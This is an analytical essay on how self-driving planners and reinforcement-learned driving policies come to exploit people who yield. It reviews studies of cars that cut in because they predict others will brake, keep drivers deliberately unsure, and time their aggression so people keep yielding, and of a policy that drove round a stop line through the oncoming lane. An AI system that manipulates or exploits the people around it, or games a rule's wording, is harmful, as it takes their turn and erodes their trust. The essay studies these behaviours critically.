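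Speed can also distort comparisons between self-driving cars and human drivers. According to *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), some studies find that pedestrians accept a gap of the same duration more often when the car is going faster. One likely reason is that people judge partly by distance. A car four seconds away is 33 metres away at 30 km/h and 56 metres away at 50 km/h. If self-driving cars travel more slowly than other traffic, pedestrians may turn down more gaps in front of them even if they don't distrust them. Other studies found that higher speeds make people less willing to cross, so researchers need to match the cars' speeds rather than correct for them afterwards.

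**Doubt about having been seen** could explain why, in a 2019 study by Nuñez Velasco and colleagues, participants who recognised a car as self-driving trusted it more but were less willing to cross. People can believe self-driving cars are generally safe and still not know whether a particular car has detected them. With a human driver, they can look for eye contact. Madigan and colleagues describe an experiment by Lagström and Lundgren (2015) in which pedestrians were especially reluctant to cross when a car slowed down but the person in the driver's seat seemed to be reading a newspaper.

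The display that Lyu and colleagues tested addressed this doubt, and participants crossed earlier when they saw it. *Wait or cross?* summarises a similar virtual-reality result from Bindschädel and colleagues (2021). The drawback in that study was that when only some self-driving cars had displays, participants became more cautious around the ones without them. A reliable signal that the car has seen a pedestrian would make crossing easier for people with the right of way, but it would also remove one of the doubts that stop others from crossing when the car has the right of way.

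### Robotaxis

Robotaxis should provide better evidence than slow shuttles on a short trial, because they drive at normal traffic speeds and people in some neighbourhoods meet them every day. But there seems to be no published study comparing the gaps pedestrians accept in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars on the same streets, as Alhuraish and colleagues did for drivers cutting in.

*The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (2025) examines how pedestrians' trust and behaviour change as they encounter robotaxis at intersections without traffic signals. The experimenters told participants that the cars, run by the Chinese company Pony AI, had no human driver, and asked them to cross as many times as possible, using their own judgement. Unlike the video experiments, this gave participants repeated experience with real self-driving cars. But the instruction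 encourages quick crossing, so participants may take gaps they would refuse on their way to work. An increase in trust also wouldn't show that pedestrians exploit the cars' yielding.

Crash records show that relying on a robotaxi to stop is often reasonable. Waymo (2026) reports that, over more than 220 million miles up to March 2026, its cars had 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers in the same areas. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, found that the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds per mile than human drivers, counting only those a person would normally report to the police.

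These figures don't show that pedestrians behave well around the cars. If more people stepped out without the right of way and the cars braked in time, the number of crashes might not rise.

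## How does a driving policy come to exploit people who brake?

A self-driving car can take a person's turn even if no engineer wrote a rule telling it to. A planner that models human drivers can choose to cut in because it predicts that the other driver will brake. A policy can also learn to cut in by trial and error in a simulator where other road users yield to it.

### Planning through the other driver's response

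Self-driving cars have traditionally predicted where other drivers are going and planned to stay out of their way. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argued that this makes the cars defensive and hard to read, because it ignores how other drivers respond to what the car does. Their planner takes those responses into account.

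The policy first needs a model of what drivers want. In her doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) describes recording a driver in a simulator and using inverse reinforcement learning to infer the preferences that would explain the driver's behaviour. The result is a reward function, a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from other cars and the edges of the road. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

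Let $c$ be a plan that the car could follow for the next few moments, and let $h$ be what the driver does with the steering wheel and pedals in that time. The planner assumes that the driver will choose the best response to the car's plan:

$$h^*(c) = \arg\max_h \; R_{\text{driver}}(c, h)$$

It then chooses the plan that pays the car most once the driver has responded:

$$c^* = \arg\max_c \; R_{\text{car}}\big(c,\, h^*(c)\big)$$

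The first optimisation is nested inside the second, because the planner has to solve the driver's problem again for every plan it considers. This is a leader-follower game, in which the car commits to an action and the driver responds. Leading is a big advantage in chicken. With the payoffs used earlier, a car that commits to going gets 100, because the driver then does better by yielding, and a car that commits to yielding gets 20.

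The model leaves out the fact that real drivers also try to influence the car, for example by speeding up to close a gap. Sadigh justifies this by saying the planner looks only a short way ahead, so a driver can guess what the car is about to do and react to it. She says the model would certainly not work well in adversarial situations.

Suppose a person is driving at 20 m/s and a self-driving car in the next lane is doing 15 m/s. If the car moves over 5 metres ahead of the driver and holds its speed, the driver has to brake at 2.5 m/s² to avoid hitting it. That is nearly four times the average deceleration that the National Academies guidelines expect when someone turns in front of traffic. With invented rewards, the choice looks like this:

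| Car's plan | Driver holds speed | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Merge behind | driver 0, car −4 | driver −10, car −4 |
| Merge 5 m ahead | driver −1,000, car −1,000 | driver −10, car 0 |

For each row, the planner works out the driver's best response. If the car merges behind, the driver holds speed, and the car gets −4 for the lost time. If the car merges ahead, the driver brakes, and the car gets 0. So the car cuts in. A planner that predicted the driver would hold speed either way would compare −4 for merging behind with −1,000 for merging ahead, and merge behind. Both planners have the same objective, but the one that predicts the driver more accurately drives more aggressively.

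The real planner can't use a table, because steering and speed vary continuously. It starts with a rough plan and improves it in small steps, using the gradient of the car's reward:

$$\frac{dR_{\text{car}}}{dc} = \frac{\partial R_{\text{car}}}{\partial c} + \frac{\partial R_{\text{car}}}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h^*}{\partial c}$$

The first term on the right is what the car gains directly by changing its plan. The second is what it gains by changing what the driver does. To calculate $\partial h^*/\partial c$, the planner uses the fact that at the driver's best response, no small change in the driver's actions would improve the driver's reward. Differentiating that condition gives

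$$\frac{\partial h^*}{\partial c} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_{\text{driver}}}{\partial h^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_{\text{driver}}}{\partial h\,\partial c}$$

If a planner treats people as moving obstacles, its gradient has no term for how the car's actions change what people do, so the gradient doesn't push it towards a plan that scores well only because somebody else brakes.

### Making people slow down, change lanes or go first

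Sadigh and colleagues report that this optimisation produced several manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver, either to slow the driver down or to reach its own goal faster. It blocked two lanes so that a driver would switch to a third. At a junction, it backed up slightly to get the other driver to go first.

Ten people then drove against the planner in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control runs described in Sadigh's thesis, the car's objective was to drive fast and avoid collisions. In the other runs, the researchers added a reward for affecting the driver in a particular way. To make people slow down, for example, they subtracted the square of the driver's speed from the car's reward. The car merged in front of people, and they drove significantly slower than in the control runs. When the car was rewarded for it,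 people also moved left or right, or went through the junction first more often. Their responses were in the direction the model predicted, though they didn't match it exactly.

The study is good evidence that a car can make people brake by planning to. It is much weaker evidence of how often a car would do so if its only objective were to reach its destination, because the researchers explicitly rewarded it for making people brake. Without that extra reward, the car still cut in to arrive sooner, but the thesis demonstrates this with a simulated driver. The human model also has no memory, so it can't represent drivers who stop braking after seeing the manoeuvre a few times.

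In the junction manoeuvre, the car gives up its turn, which is the opposite of exploitation. The same calculation can produce a considerate car or a pushy one, depending on the objective. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh's plain-language account of this research, describes the resulting manoeuvres as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer, and compares them to the way any car nudges into a lane to get others to slow down. This is a fair point, since a car that never made anyone slow down might never get onto a busy motorway. The problem in the worked example is that the driver's loss of 10 points did not lower the car's score.

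### Charging the car for the inconvenience

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, noticed that as planners got better at predicting people, cars went from too conservative to too aggressive. Their remedy is to make the car pay for the inconvenience it causes. They work with costs, which the car tries to minimise, rather than rewards:

$$C = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda \cdot \max\{0,\; C_{\text{driver}} - C_{\text{driver}}^{\text{alt}}\}$$

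Here $C_{\text{self}}$ covers the car's own safety, speed, comfort and progress, and $C_{\text{driver}}$ is the driver's cost under the car's plan. $C_{\text{driver}}^{\text{alt}}$ is the driver's cost under some better alternative, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the difference between the two driver costs.

Without the subtraction, the car would add the driver's whole cost to its own and be penalized for delays it didn't cause, such as those from a slow lorry further ahead. Sun and colleagues say this could make the car too conservative. The $\max$ means the car gets no credit for leaving a driver better off than in the alternative. They base this choice on prospect theory, the psychological theory that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

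In the merge above, the driver would have lost nothing if left alone, so cutting in 5 metres ahead now costs the car $10\lambda$. Suppose that the car could also change lanes 1.5 seconds sooner, with a sharper swerve that costs its passengers 1 point. The driver is catching up at 5 m/s, so the gap would be 12.5 metres and the necessary braking only 1 m/s². If discomfort grows with the square of the braking, the driver loses 1.6 points instead of 10. The car then has three plans to compare:

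| Plan | Car's total cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in 5 m ahead | $10\lambda$ | $\lambda$ is below about 0.12 |
| Merge sooner, 12.5 m ahead | $1 + 1.6\lambda$ | $\lambda$ is between about 0.12 and 1.9 |
| Merge behind | $4$ | $\lambda$ is above about 1.9 |

Simulations by Sun and colleagues show the same pattern. On a one-tenth-scale road, both cars started at the equivalent of about 31 km/h. Without the courtesy term, the car merged with a small gap and the driver braked. With a moderate $\lambda$, it left a larger gap, so the driver didn't have to brake hard. With a high $\lambda$, the gap was large enough for the driver to maintain speed. When both cars started slightly faster, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind. In a left turn across an oncoming driver, the selfish car turned at once and forced the driver to brake, while the courteous one waited in the middle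 of the junction.

How much a self-driving car inconveniences a driver depends on what the car's behavior is compared with. Sun and colleagues try three alternatives: the car isn't there, it does everything it can to help the driver, or it carries on exactly as before. All three lead to the same behavior in the lane change and the left turn, but not when a driver wants to turn right and the self-driving car is coming straight on from the left. If the alternative is that the car carries on, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so going first doesn't count as an added inconvenience and the car does so. Under the other two, the car brakes and lets the driver turn.

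None of these alternatives accounts for who has the right of way. A driver turning onto a road usually has to wait for traffic already on it, so two of the three make the car yield when it probably has the right of way. The third gets this case right, but it would also excuse a car that kept driving towards someone it should have yielded to. An alternative in which both parties follow the rules would be better for measuring exploitation.

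The courtesy term also helps explain how people drive. Sun and colleagues fitted cost functions with and without it to 100 recorded lane changes on Interstate 80 in California, then tried to reproduce another 53. With the term, the simulated paths were significantly closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. Human drivers therefore seem to give some weight to the trouble they cause others, which the planner without the courtesy term does not.

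Sun and colleagues acknowledge that $\lambda$ is hard to set, and say that copying its value from human drivers might not give people the cars they want. Their car is courteous to only one driver at a time. In one simulation with a high $\lambda$, it backed up to block a third car so that the favoured driver could pass undisturbed. The penalty also depends on the model of the human driver, so if that model underestimates how much a sudden cut-in frightens someone, the penalty for cutting in will be too small.

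### Finding out who gives way

Some drivers brake for a merging car and others don't, so a planner that relies on a single model of the average driver will sometimes be wrong. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) let the car probe a driver to find out whether that driver will brake.

Suppose the car's software treats a driver as equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If the car nudges towards the driver's lane, an attentive driver brakes 90 per cent of the time and a distracted one 20 per cent. If the driver brakes, the probability that they are attentive rises from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82 per cent. If the car stays in the middle of its own lane, both kinds of driver carry on as before, so the probability stays at 50 per cent.

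To make the car seek out this information, the planner adds a bonus to its usual reward:

$$r = r_{\text{car}} + k\,\big[H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})\big]$$

Here $b_t$ is the car's current belief about the driver, the entropy $H$ measures how uncertain that belief is, and $k$ sets how much weight the information gets. In Sadigh's simulations, the bonus led the car to inch forward at junctions, nudge into another lane and brake slightly in front of people.

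Probing can make driving safer, because a car that discovers a distracted driver can stay out of the way. But it also makes people react just so the car can learn about them, and it sorts them by how readily they yield.

A merging planner from the Beijing Institute of Technology uses that sorting to choose where to enter. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) represents a driver's style as a number between 0 and 1, where a higher number means caring more about speed and less about comfort. The car's first estimate is the middle of the range. It then predicts whether the driver will speed up or yield, and narrows the range when the prediction is wrong.

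The test has five simulated cars on the main road, all doing 10 m/s. In the first scenario, the self-driving car accelerated on the ramp after about two seconds, aiming for the space ahead of the third car. That car was set to drive aggressively, following about a second behind the car in front, and half a second later it accelerated to close the space. The self-driving car raised its estimate of the driver's aggressiveness, gave up, and merged ahead of the next car back, a conservative one set to keep a two-second distance. The space ahead of the aggressive car had been larger at the start, about 36 metres compared with 26 ahead of the conservative car, but the other driver's willingness to yield mattered more.

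When Liu and colleagues made the third car conservative, the self-driving car accelerated and merged ahead of it. When all five cars were aggressive, the self-driving car kept slowing down until it could merge.

It is unclear whether this is exploitation. The self-driving car dropped back when the aggressive driver refused to let it in, as a driver asking for room would. Over 100 runs of the first scenario it had no collisions, and its manoeuvres caused less abrupt changes in acceleration than those of three rival planners (an average of 0.25 m/s³, compared with 0.31 for the best of the others). Human drivers also look for someone who will let them in. Still, the most considerate drivers make room while aggressive drivers keep their place, so a fleet of such cars would cut in front of the same patient people day after day.

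All of these drivers were simulated with the intelligent driver model, a simple rule for keeping a distance from the car ahead. The planner also assumes that a driver's style never changes. A fixed human model can't show whether a patient driver would stay patient.

Reinforcement learning could also teach a car to single out cautious drivers without explicitly estimating anyone's driving style. If cautious simulated drivers make room whenever the car speeds up, and others don't, speeding up earns a high reward only around the cautious ones. Training would then make the car more likely to speed up around cautious drivers and less likely to do so around others.

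### Practising against copies of itself

Self-play needs no human model. As the policy learns to push in, its copies in the other cars learn to cope with it.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained policies this way for the equivalent of about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on a single graphics card. Each car received a reward of +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road.

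Nothing in that reward mentions speed, but like most reinforcement learning it discounts the future. Each tenth of a second of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1 per cent. Suppose a car can reach its destination in 4 seconds by going first or in 6 seconds by waiting, and that going first leads to a crash after 2 seconds if the other car doesn't yield. Arriving after 4 seconds is worth $0.99^{40}$, or 0.67, and arriving after 6 is worth $0.99^{60}$, or 0.55. The crash costs $0.99^{20}$, or 0.82. If a crash ends the drive, going first pays when the probability $p$ that the other car yields satisfies

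$$0.67\,p - 0.82\,(1-p) > 0.55, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.92.$$

A trained copy of the policy also loses a point if it crashes, so it has a strong incentive to brake. The car can soon estimate the chance that the copy will brake at more than 92 per cent. The policy then learns to go, and it may also go when it meets a person.

The policies that Cornelisse and colleagues trained on this reward alone drove aggressively, taking narrow gaps where a more patient driver would wait. The researchers attribute the hurry to discounting, and note that people usually want to arrive on time rather than as early as possible.

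To make the policy drive more like a person, they added a small amount of human data. They took 200 nine-second recordings of human drivers at the wheel of Waymo's cars, 30 minutes in all, and trained an imitation policy on them. This policy was a poor driver, completing only 37 per cent of its test drives without a crash or leaving the road. But it could serve as an anchor. During self-play, the main policy $\pi$ paid a penalty for choosing actions that the imitation policy $\tau$ would have been unlikely to choose:

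$$L = L_{\text{self-play}} + 0.075 \cdot D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$$

$L$ is the loss that training is meant to reduce, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are. The anchored policy can still learn to avoid crashes that the imitation policy would have had, but training favors human-like ways of avoiding them.

| Test among recorded drivers | Self-play only | With 30 minutes of human data |
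|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reached the goal with no collision and without leaving the road | 96.7% | 96.8% |

The at-fault collisions also became less severe. Without the anchor, 23.3 per cent of them changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h), compared with 2.0 per cent for an anchored policy. With the anchor, drives took 6.4 seconds on average instead of 3.8. From watching videos, Cornelisse and colleagues judge that the anchored cars kept longer following distances, avoided cutting in and yielded at junctions. These results don't show whether the anchor would still work if people began to drive differently.

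### Drivers who can't brake

This test can't show a policy exploiting people who yield, because the recorded drivers don't react to the self-driving car. Each follows the path that a real vehicle took, even if the self-driving car is now in the way. A policy that counts on others to brake will therefore crash into them or be hit, whereas on a real road the person might have braked and lost a place in traffic.

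The definition of an at-fault collision makes this exploitation harder to see. Cornelisse and colleagues count a collision as the policy's fault only if the other vehicle was in front of the car and the car was moving towards it. If the car cuts in too closely and the driver behind hits it, that doesn't count, so the drop in at-fault collisions from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent isn't a measure of courtesy. Subtracting at-fault collisions from the total leaves 0.6 per cent for the policy trained only by self-play and 1.3 per cent for the anchored one. Perhaps the slower anchored cars were more often hit from behind by recorded vehicles, which couldn't brake, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

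Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the policies among cars that brake, simulated with the intelligent driver model, in 200 of the most interactive scenes. The policy without human data had at-fault collisions in 4.9 per cent of drives among recorded drivers and 3.8 per cent among cars that could brake. The anchored policy had about the same rate in both, 2.6 and 2.8 per cent. This would be expected if the policy without human data relied more on others to make room, but the differences are only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the figures.

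A policy trained among recorded drivers can't learn to rely on others braking for it, because recorded drivers don't react to it. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies this way, and they had at-fault collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of drives among recorded drivers. But the policies did worse among copies of themselves, at 0.8 to 1.2 per cent, probably because they had never practised with anyone who responded to them.

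### Which traffic rules emerge in Tartu

Two copies of a policy can avoid crashing into each other without following the right-of-way rule. Sisask and colleagues trained their policies by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with no human driving data and no penalty for failing to yield at a junction. They then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, timed so they would collide if neither changed speed.

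There were no collisions, but the car on the main road yielded in 59 per cent of the encounters. When the researchers hid the line where the side-road car should give way, the outcome changed in only one encounter. Evidently, something other than priority determined which copy yielded.

This works as long as both cars run the same policy. A driver on the main road who expects the side-road car to wait would have to brake when it pulls out. By the definition used here, the car would be going when it was the driver's turn, having learned to do so from partners that yielded.

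Tests with other kinds of traffic suggest the policies did expect too much help. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 56 failures among cars that followed the intelligent driver model. In 11 per cent, the self-driving car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it from the side or behind. In another simulator, the car sometimes pulled out to overtake while a vehicle was coming the other way. Both stopped in time, but then neither did anything to resolve the standoff. The researchers say their policies performed poorly partly because they relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation.

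The researchers had included one safeguard against this. They gave each simulated car a random penalty for collisions, which the other cars couldn't see, so some cars had very small penalties. In 49 per cent of the collisions recorded late in training, at least one of the two cars had a penalty in the lowest tenth of the range. Training with reckless cars should make a policy more careful around everyone, just as a few bad drivers make pedestrians wait for good ones too, but in Tartu it did not teach the policy who has priority.

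The policy usually let pedestrians go first if they were already crossing, but not if they were waiting. When someone stood waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39 per cent of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14 per cent, passed behind them in another 71 per cent, and drove across in front of them in the remaining 15 per cent.

The policy can't have learned this from pedestrians yielding, because the simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths and never stopped for a car. A more likely explanation is that the reward gave the car no reason to stop for anyone who wasn't in its way, including someone standing at the kerb. The result still looks like exploitation of people who yield, because the person loses their turn either way.

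Training can also produce a policy that follows the letter of a rule but not its purpose. The simulator penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed, the car drove round the line through the oncoming lane. An objective that penalised making others brake would also need careful wording, or a policy might find a way to take someone's place without incurring the penalty.

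### What the other driver experiences

In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) write that researchers who develop planners of this kind usually report the car's speed, safety margins and computing time, and mostly test the planners without human drivers. Even when people take part, the analysis tends to be coarse. They cite a study by Sadigh's group in which eight participants drove while either attentive or distracted, and the researchers systematically analysed only whether the participants yielded to the car.

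Scarì and colleagues tested the planner from Sadigh's group in a driving simulator, where people encountered it in a motorway merge. They compared these merges with merges between two human drivers. They measured whether merges succeeded, how safe the drivers felt, how hard they had to work, and how aggressive and predictable they found the other vehicle.

If merging success is the only measure, a car that cuts in and makes someone brake scores as well as one that finds a comfortable gap. Drivers' reports can reveal the difference, but people may also call a car aggressive when it is only keeping a place it is entitled to.

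## Do people keep yielding once they know the car?

Sadigh and colleagues designed their planner on the assumption that a driver who brakes once for a merging car will brake for the same manoeuvre again. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested this by having people encounter such a car repeatedly. At first the car could slow them down, but it became less effective as they got to know it. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) extended the research with a planner that accounts for people adapting.

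In both papers, a car influences a person if it changes how the person behaves and earns more reward as a result. Short-term influence works for the first few encounters, and long-term influence still works after the person has had time to learn what the car does. Both count as influence whether the person ends up better or worse off.

### Thirty-six encounters

Forty-five people took part online and ten in a driving simulator. Each met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. Online participants watched an animation of how each encounter began, then chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. Simulator participants used a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured how far they travelled along the road before time ran out.

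The car used the nested optimisation from the previous section and treated every encounter as a new leader-follower game. At each moment its reward was

$$r_{\text{car}} = -v_{\text{driver}} - 10 \cdot [\text{collision}]$$

where $v_{\text{driver}}$ is the participant's speed and the bracket equals 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. The car earned nothing for getting anywhere itself. Sagheb and colleagues give the example of a car that keeps other drivers below the speed limit, but the formula contains no speed limit, so the car earns more by stopping a driver than by slowing one to a legal speed. Participants earned points for moving forward and lost them for crashing or leaving the road, and the car's human model assumed that they would maximise this score.

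The researchers compared each participant's first encounter with the last:

| Setting | Online: choosing to pass | Simulator: distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | more often (Z = −4.583, p < .001) | further (t = −2.4, p < .05) |
| Intersection | more often (Z = −3.838, p < .001) | further (t = −3.1, p < .05) |
| Roundabout | no significant change (Z = −1.155, p = .248) | further (t = −5.6, p < .001) |
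| All three | more often (Z = −5.798, p < .001) | further (t = −5.952, p < .001) |

The negative signs mean only that the first value was lower than the last. These statistics show that chance is an unlikely explanation, but not how many more people passed the car.

Online participants rarely yielded at the roundabout even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so their yielding could not fall much. Simulator participants got further at the roundabout by the end, but they may have found a quicker way through without changing their minds about who should go first.

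Simulator participants could also have improved by getting used to the controls. To prevent this, the researchers had them practise in each setting, without the self-driving car, until they consistently reached expert-level scores. But they didn't practise handling another vehicle. A comparison group that met a less predictable car would have shown how much of the improvement came from knowing this one. The online result helps here because those participants chose from a menu, which takes no driving skill.

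### Getting in first

Once the car has cut in, braking is still the driver's best response, even on the thirty-sixth encounter. But experience changes what the driver does beforehand. A driver who knows the car is about to merge can accelerate to close the gap, or change lanes early and pass. According to Sagheb and colleagues, online participants learned to ignore the car's manoeuvres, while those in the simulator learned to anticipate and avoid them.

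A driver who closes the space first becomes the leader in the game. The car loses reward in a collision, so its best response is to stay out. The car's planner can't predict this because it always models the car as the leader.

The extra distance shows that the car had become worse at slowing participants down. It isn't evidence that they had begun to exploit the car, because changing lanes to avoid being cut off doesn't take anybody's turn. Real drivers might take longer to stop yielding, since a crash in the experiment only lost participants points. But changing lanes early is a fairly safe way to avoid a merging car on a real highway too.

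### Planning for a driver who learns

Sagheb and colleagues' remedy is a dynamic human model, in which people's responses to the car change with experience. It describes the driver with three equations:

$$a = \pi(s, z), \qquad z' = g_{\text{short}}(s, a_{\text{car}}, a, z, \phi), \qquad \phi' = g_{\text{long}}(s, a_{\text{car}}, a, \phi)$$

In the first, the driver's action $a$ depends on the traffic situation $s$ and a hidden strategy $z$, such as driving defensively or aggressively. The second updates the strategy after the car acts, based on $\phi$, the driver's rules for responding, such as "slow down if the car merges, otherwise speed up". The third lets the rules themselves change. After several merges, the driver might switch to "speed up as soon as the car drifts towards my lane".

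Earlier planners left out the third equation. Some let a driver's strategy change from one encounter to the next, but always by the same rules.

The car can't observe $z$ or $\phi$, so it estimates both from the driver's actions. The probing car in the previous section did much the same with attentive and distracted drivers, but this car also allows for the possibility that the driver may have changed rules.

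The car then looks for the actions with the highest expected total reward, counting their effects on both the traffic now and the driver's later behaviour. A successful merge can score badly if it makes the driver likely to block the next five. Finding the exact answer is usually impractical, so the software samples possible futures and searches among them.

In one of the simulations, the driver became more aggressive if the car had merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters, and became defensive again after a crash. If a car cuts in every time, this driver turns aggressive after four merges. A car that had learned the rule could cut in every second time, never exceed three in six, and merge in front 50 times in 100 encounters. This alternating plan is only an illustration, but over 100 simulated encounters, the car with the dynamic model held the driver back more than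 the leader-follower planner did and had fewer collisions.

The dynamic planner had an advantage in that test because its human model already contained the two modes the simulated driver could switch between, leading and following. Real drivers may adapt in ways the model doesn't include.

### Twenty drivers and three cars

Sagheb and colleagues next tried the planner on 20 people in the simulator. Each participant practised for about five minutes, then met each of three versions of the car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, for 180 encounters in all. One version used the original leader-follower planner. Another added random noise to that planner's steering and acceleration, to see whether slight unpredictability was enough to stop people from anticipating the car. The third used the dynamic human model. All three had the same reward for slowing the participant.

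In both settings, participants made less progress against the car with the dynamic model than against either of the others (p < .001 for each comparison). The planner had a larger effect on the highway (F = 97.7) than at the intersection (F = 25.9). The car with the dynamic model also had fewer collisions than both alternatives at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway.

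Participants found the car with the dynamic model harder to predict than the other two, and were more likely to say they had changed their own driving because of it. The noise did little to make the car less predictable, because a lane change is still obvious when the car wobbles a little.

These results are weaker evidence of lasting influence than they first appear. The main tests compare average progress over all 30 encounters, so a car that slowed people more from the beginning would also do better on them, even if its influence faded as quickly as the other cars' did. The researchers do show examples in which the dynamic car still crosses ahead of a participant at the end, while the other two no longer do. The sample size in the tests is 600 encounters per planner and setting, but these came from only 20 people, most of whom had played racing games.

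### Keeping people guessing

The 2022 paper tried a simpler remedy, which was to reward the car for leaving people uncertain about its objective:

$$R = R_{\text{car}} + \lambda H(b)$$

Here $b$ is the person's belief about whether the car wants to avoid a collision, $H$ is how uncertain that belief is, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot may mislead people.

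The researchers tested the idea with a drone that repeatedly crossed the path of people walking across a room. Eleven people met two versions 25 times each. The predictable drone always backed away when a person came within a certain distance, while the other varied that distance at random. They noticed people insisting on going first more often as they got to know the predictable drone. The predictable drone spent more time backing away in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .09).

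Overall, the unpredictable drone spent much less time backing away. This may be only partly because people yielded to it, since the time also depends on how close the drone let them come.

In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) measured how unpredictability affects people's trust. Thirty people drove in a simulator while a self-driving car ahead of them in the next lane tried to merge into theirs. Each person encountered three versions of the car, 20 times each. The transparent version made it easy to tell whether it would yield, and the unpredictable version tried to keep drivers unsure. The third version switched between the two, becoming unpredictable when fewer than three of its last five merges had succeeded or when it estimated that the driver expected it to yield.

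Let $\phi$ now be the driver's belief, from 0 to 1, that the car will yield. The unpredictable version tries to minimise

$$C = 0.8\,(1 - H(\phi))^2 + 0.2\,\phi^2$$

along with keeping to its limits on collision risk. If the driver is 90 per cent sure that the car will yield, $H$ is 0.47 and the cost is 0.39. If the driver is 90 per cent sure that it won't, the cost is 0.23. At 50 per cent, it is only 0.05. The car therefore prefers a driver who can't tell what it will do to one who is sure that it will push in.

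Participants made more and more progress against the transparent car as they learned that it would let them keep their place. The other two held them back, with no significant difference between them. But participants didn't like being held back this way, as their median ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 show:

| | Transparent | Switching | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
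| Felt comfortable | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Felt tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The switching car lost less of people's trust than the unpredictable one did, but it made them just as tense. Mun and colleagues also ran the switching software on a small electric vehicle, which merged ahead of a human driver in ten repeated encounters. That shows the software can run in real time, but it is little evidence of how drivers in general would adapt.

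Mun and colleagues conclude from a simulation that a car loses its influence on drivers by being predictable, even if it is predictably assertive. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when unsure about the car and aggressive once they had been sure about it for a while, so the simulation could hardly have produced any other result. A real driver who is certain that a car won't yield has a good reason to brake.

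Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about unpredictability. In their simulated driving experiment, a self-driving car did better with human participants when its strategy was less random, because people could work out what it was doing and respond to it. The results may differ because Karabag and colleagues studied situations where the two sides aren't adversaries, so the car benefits from being understood. The car in Sagheb and colleagues' experiments gained reward by making people slow down.

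### Exploiting people for longer

When a car relies on a fixed model of human behavior, people can limit how much it exploits their yielding by learning how it behaves. They lose their place to the car a few times, then find a way to stop it. Learning protects them less against a car with a dynamic model, because the car can predict when they will stop yielding and become less aggressive before that happens.

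A car following the alternating plan described earlier would wait behind the driver about as often as it cut in, and an observer might attribute the waiting to courtesy. Engineers could test this by setting the planner to treat the next encounter as the last. A car designed to be courteous would be just as likely to wait, but one that waits only to keep the driver yielding in later encounters would cut in.

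Mun and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which drivers exploit a hesitant car by refusing to let it merge. But a driver already in the lane normally has the right of way, so a car that merges by unsettling that driver is closer to exploiting them. Calling the refusal exploitation would be more accurate if the car's lane were ending and local drivers customarily took turns.

Modelling how people adapt can also benefit them. It led to fewer collisions at the intersection in the 20-person study. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) had a robot plan around how people learn, to help them get better at controlling it remotely. Sagheb and colleagues' car had a different objective, so better predictions made it better at slowing people down.

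### A thousand cars with one driver

A fleet's cars can all run the same policy, so meeting many of them is like meeting the same driver many times. Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). A commuter who has five encounters a day with such cars would reach 36 encounters, the number in Sagheb and colleagues' first experiment, in just over a week.

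Karabag and colleagues model this as a repeated game in which each version of the software is one fixed strategy. A pedestrian decides whether to cross based on how often the car has stopped before. If the car always does the same thing, one encounter reveals its strategy. If it acts at random, the car's loss from people misjudging it shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$, ignoring constant factors, where $k$ is the number of encounters. Halving this upper bound on the loss therefore takes four times as many encounters.

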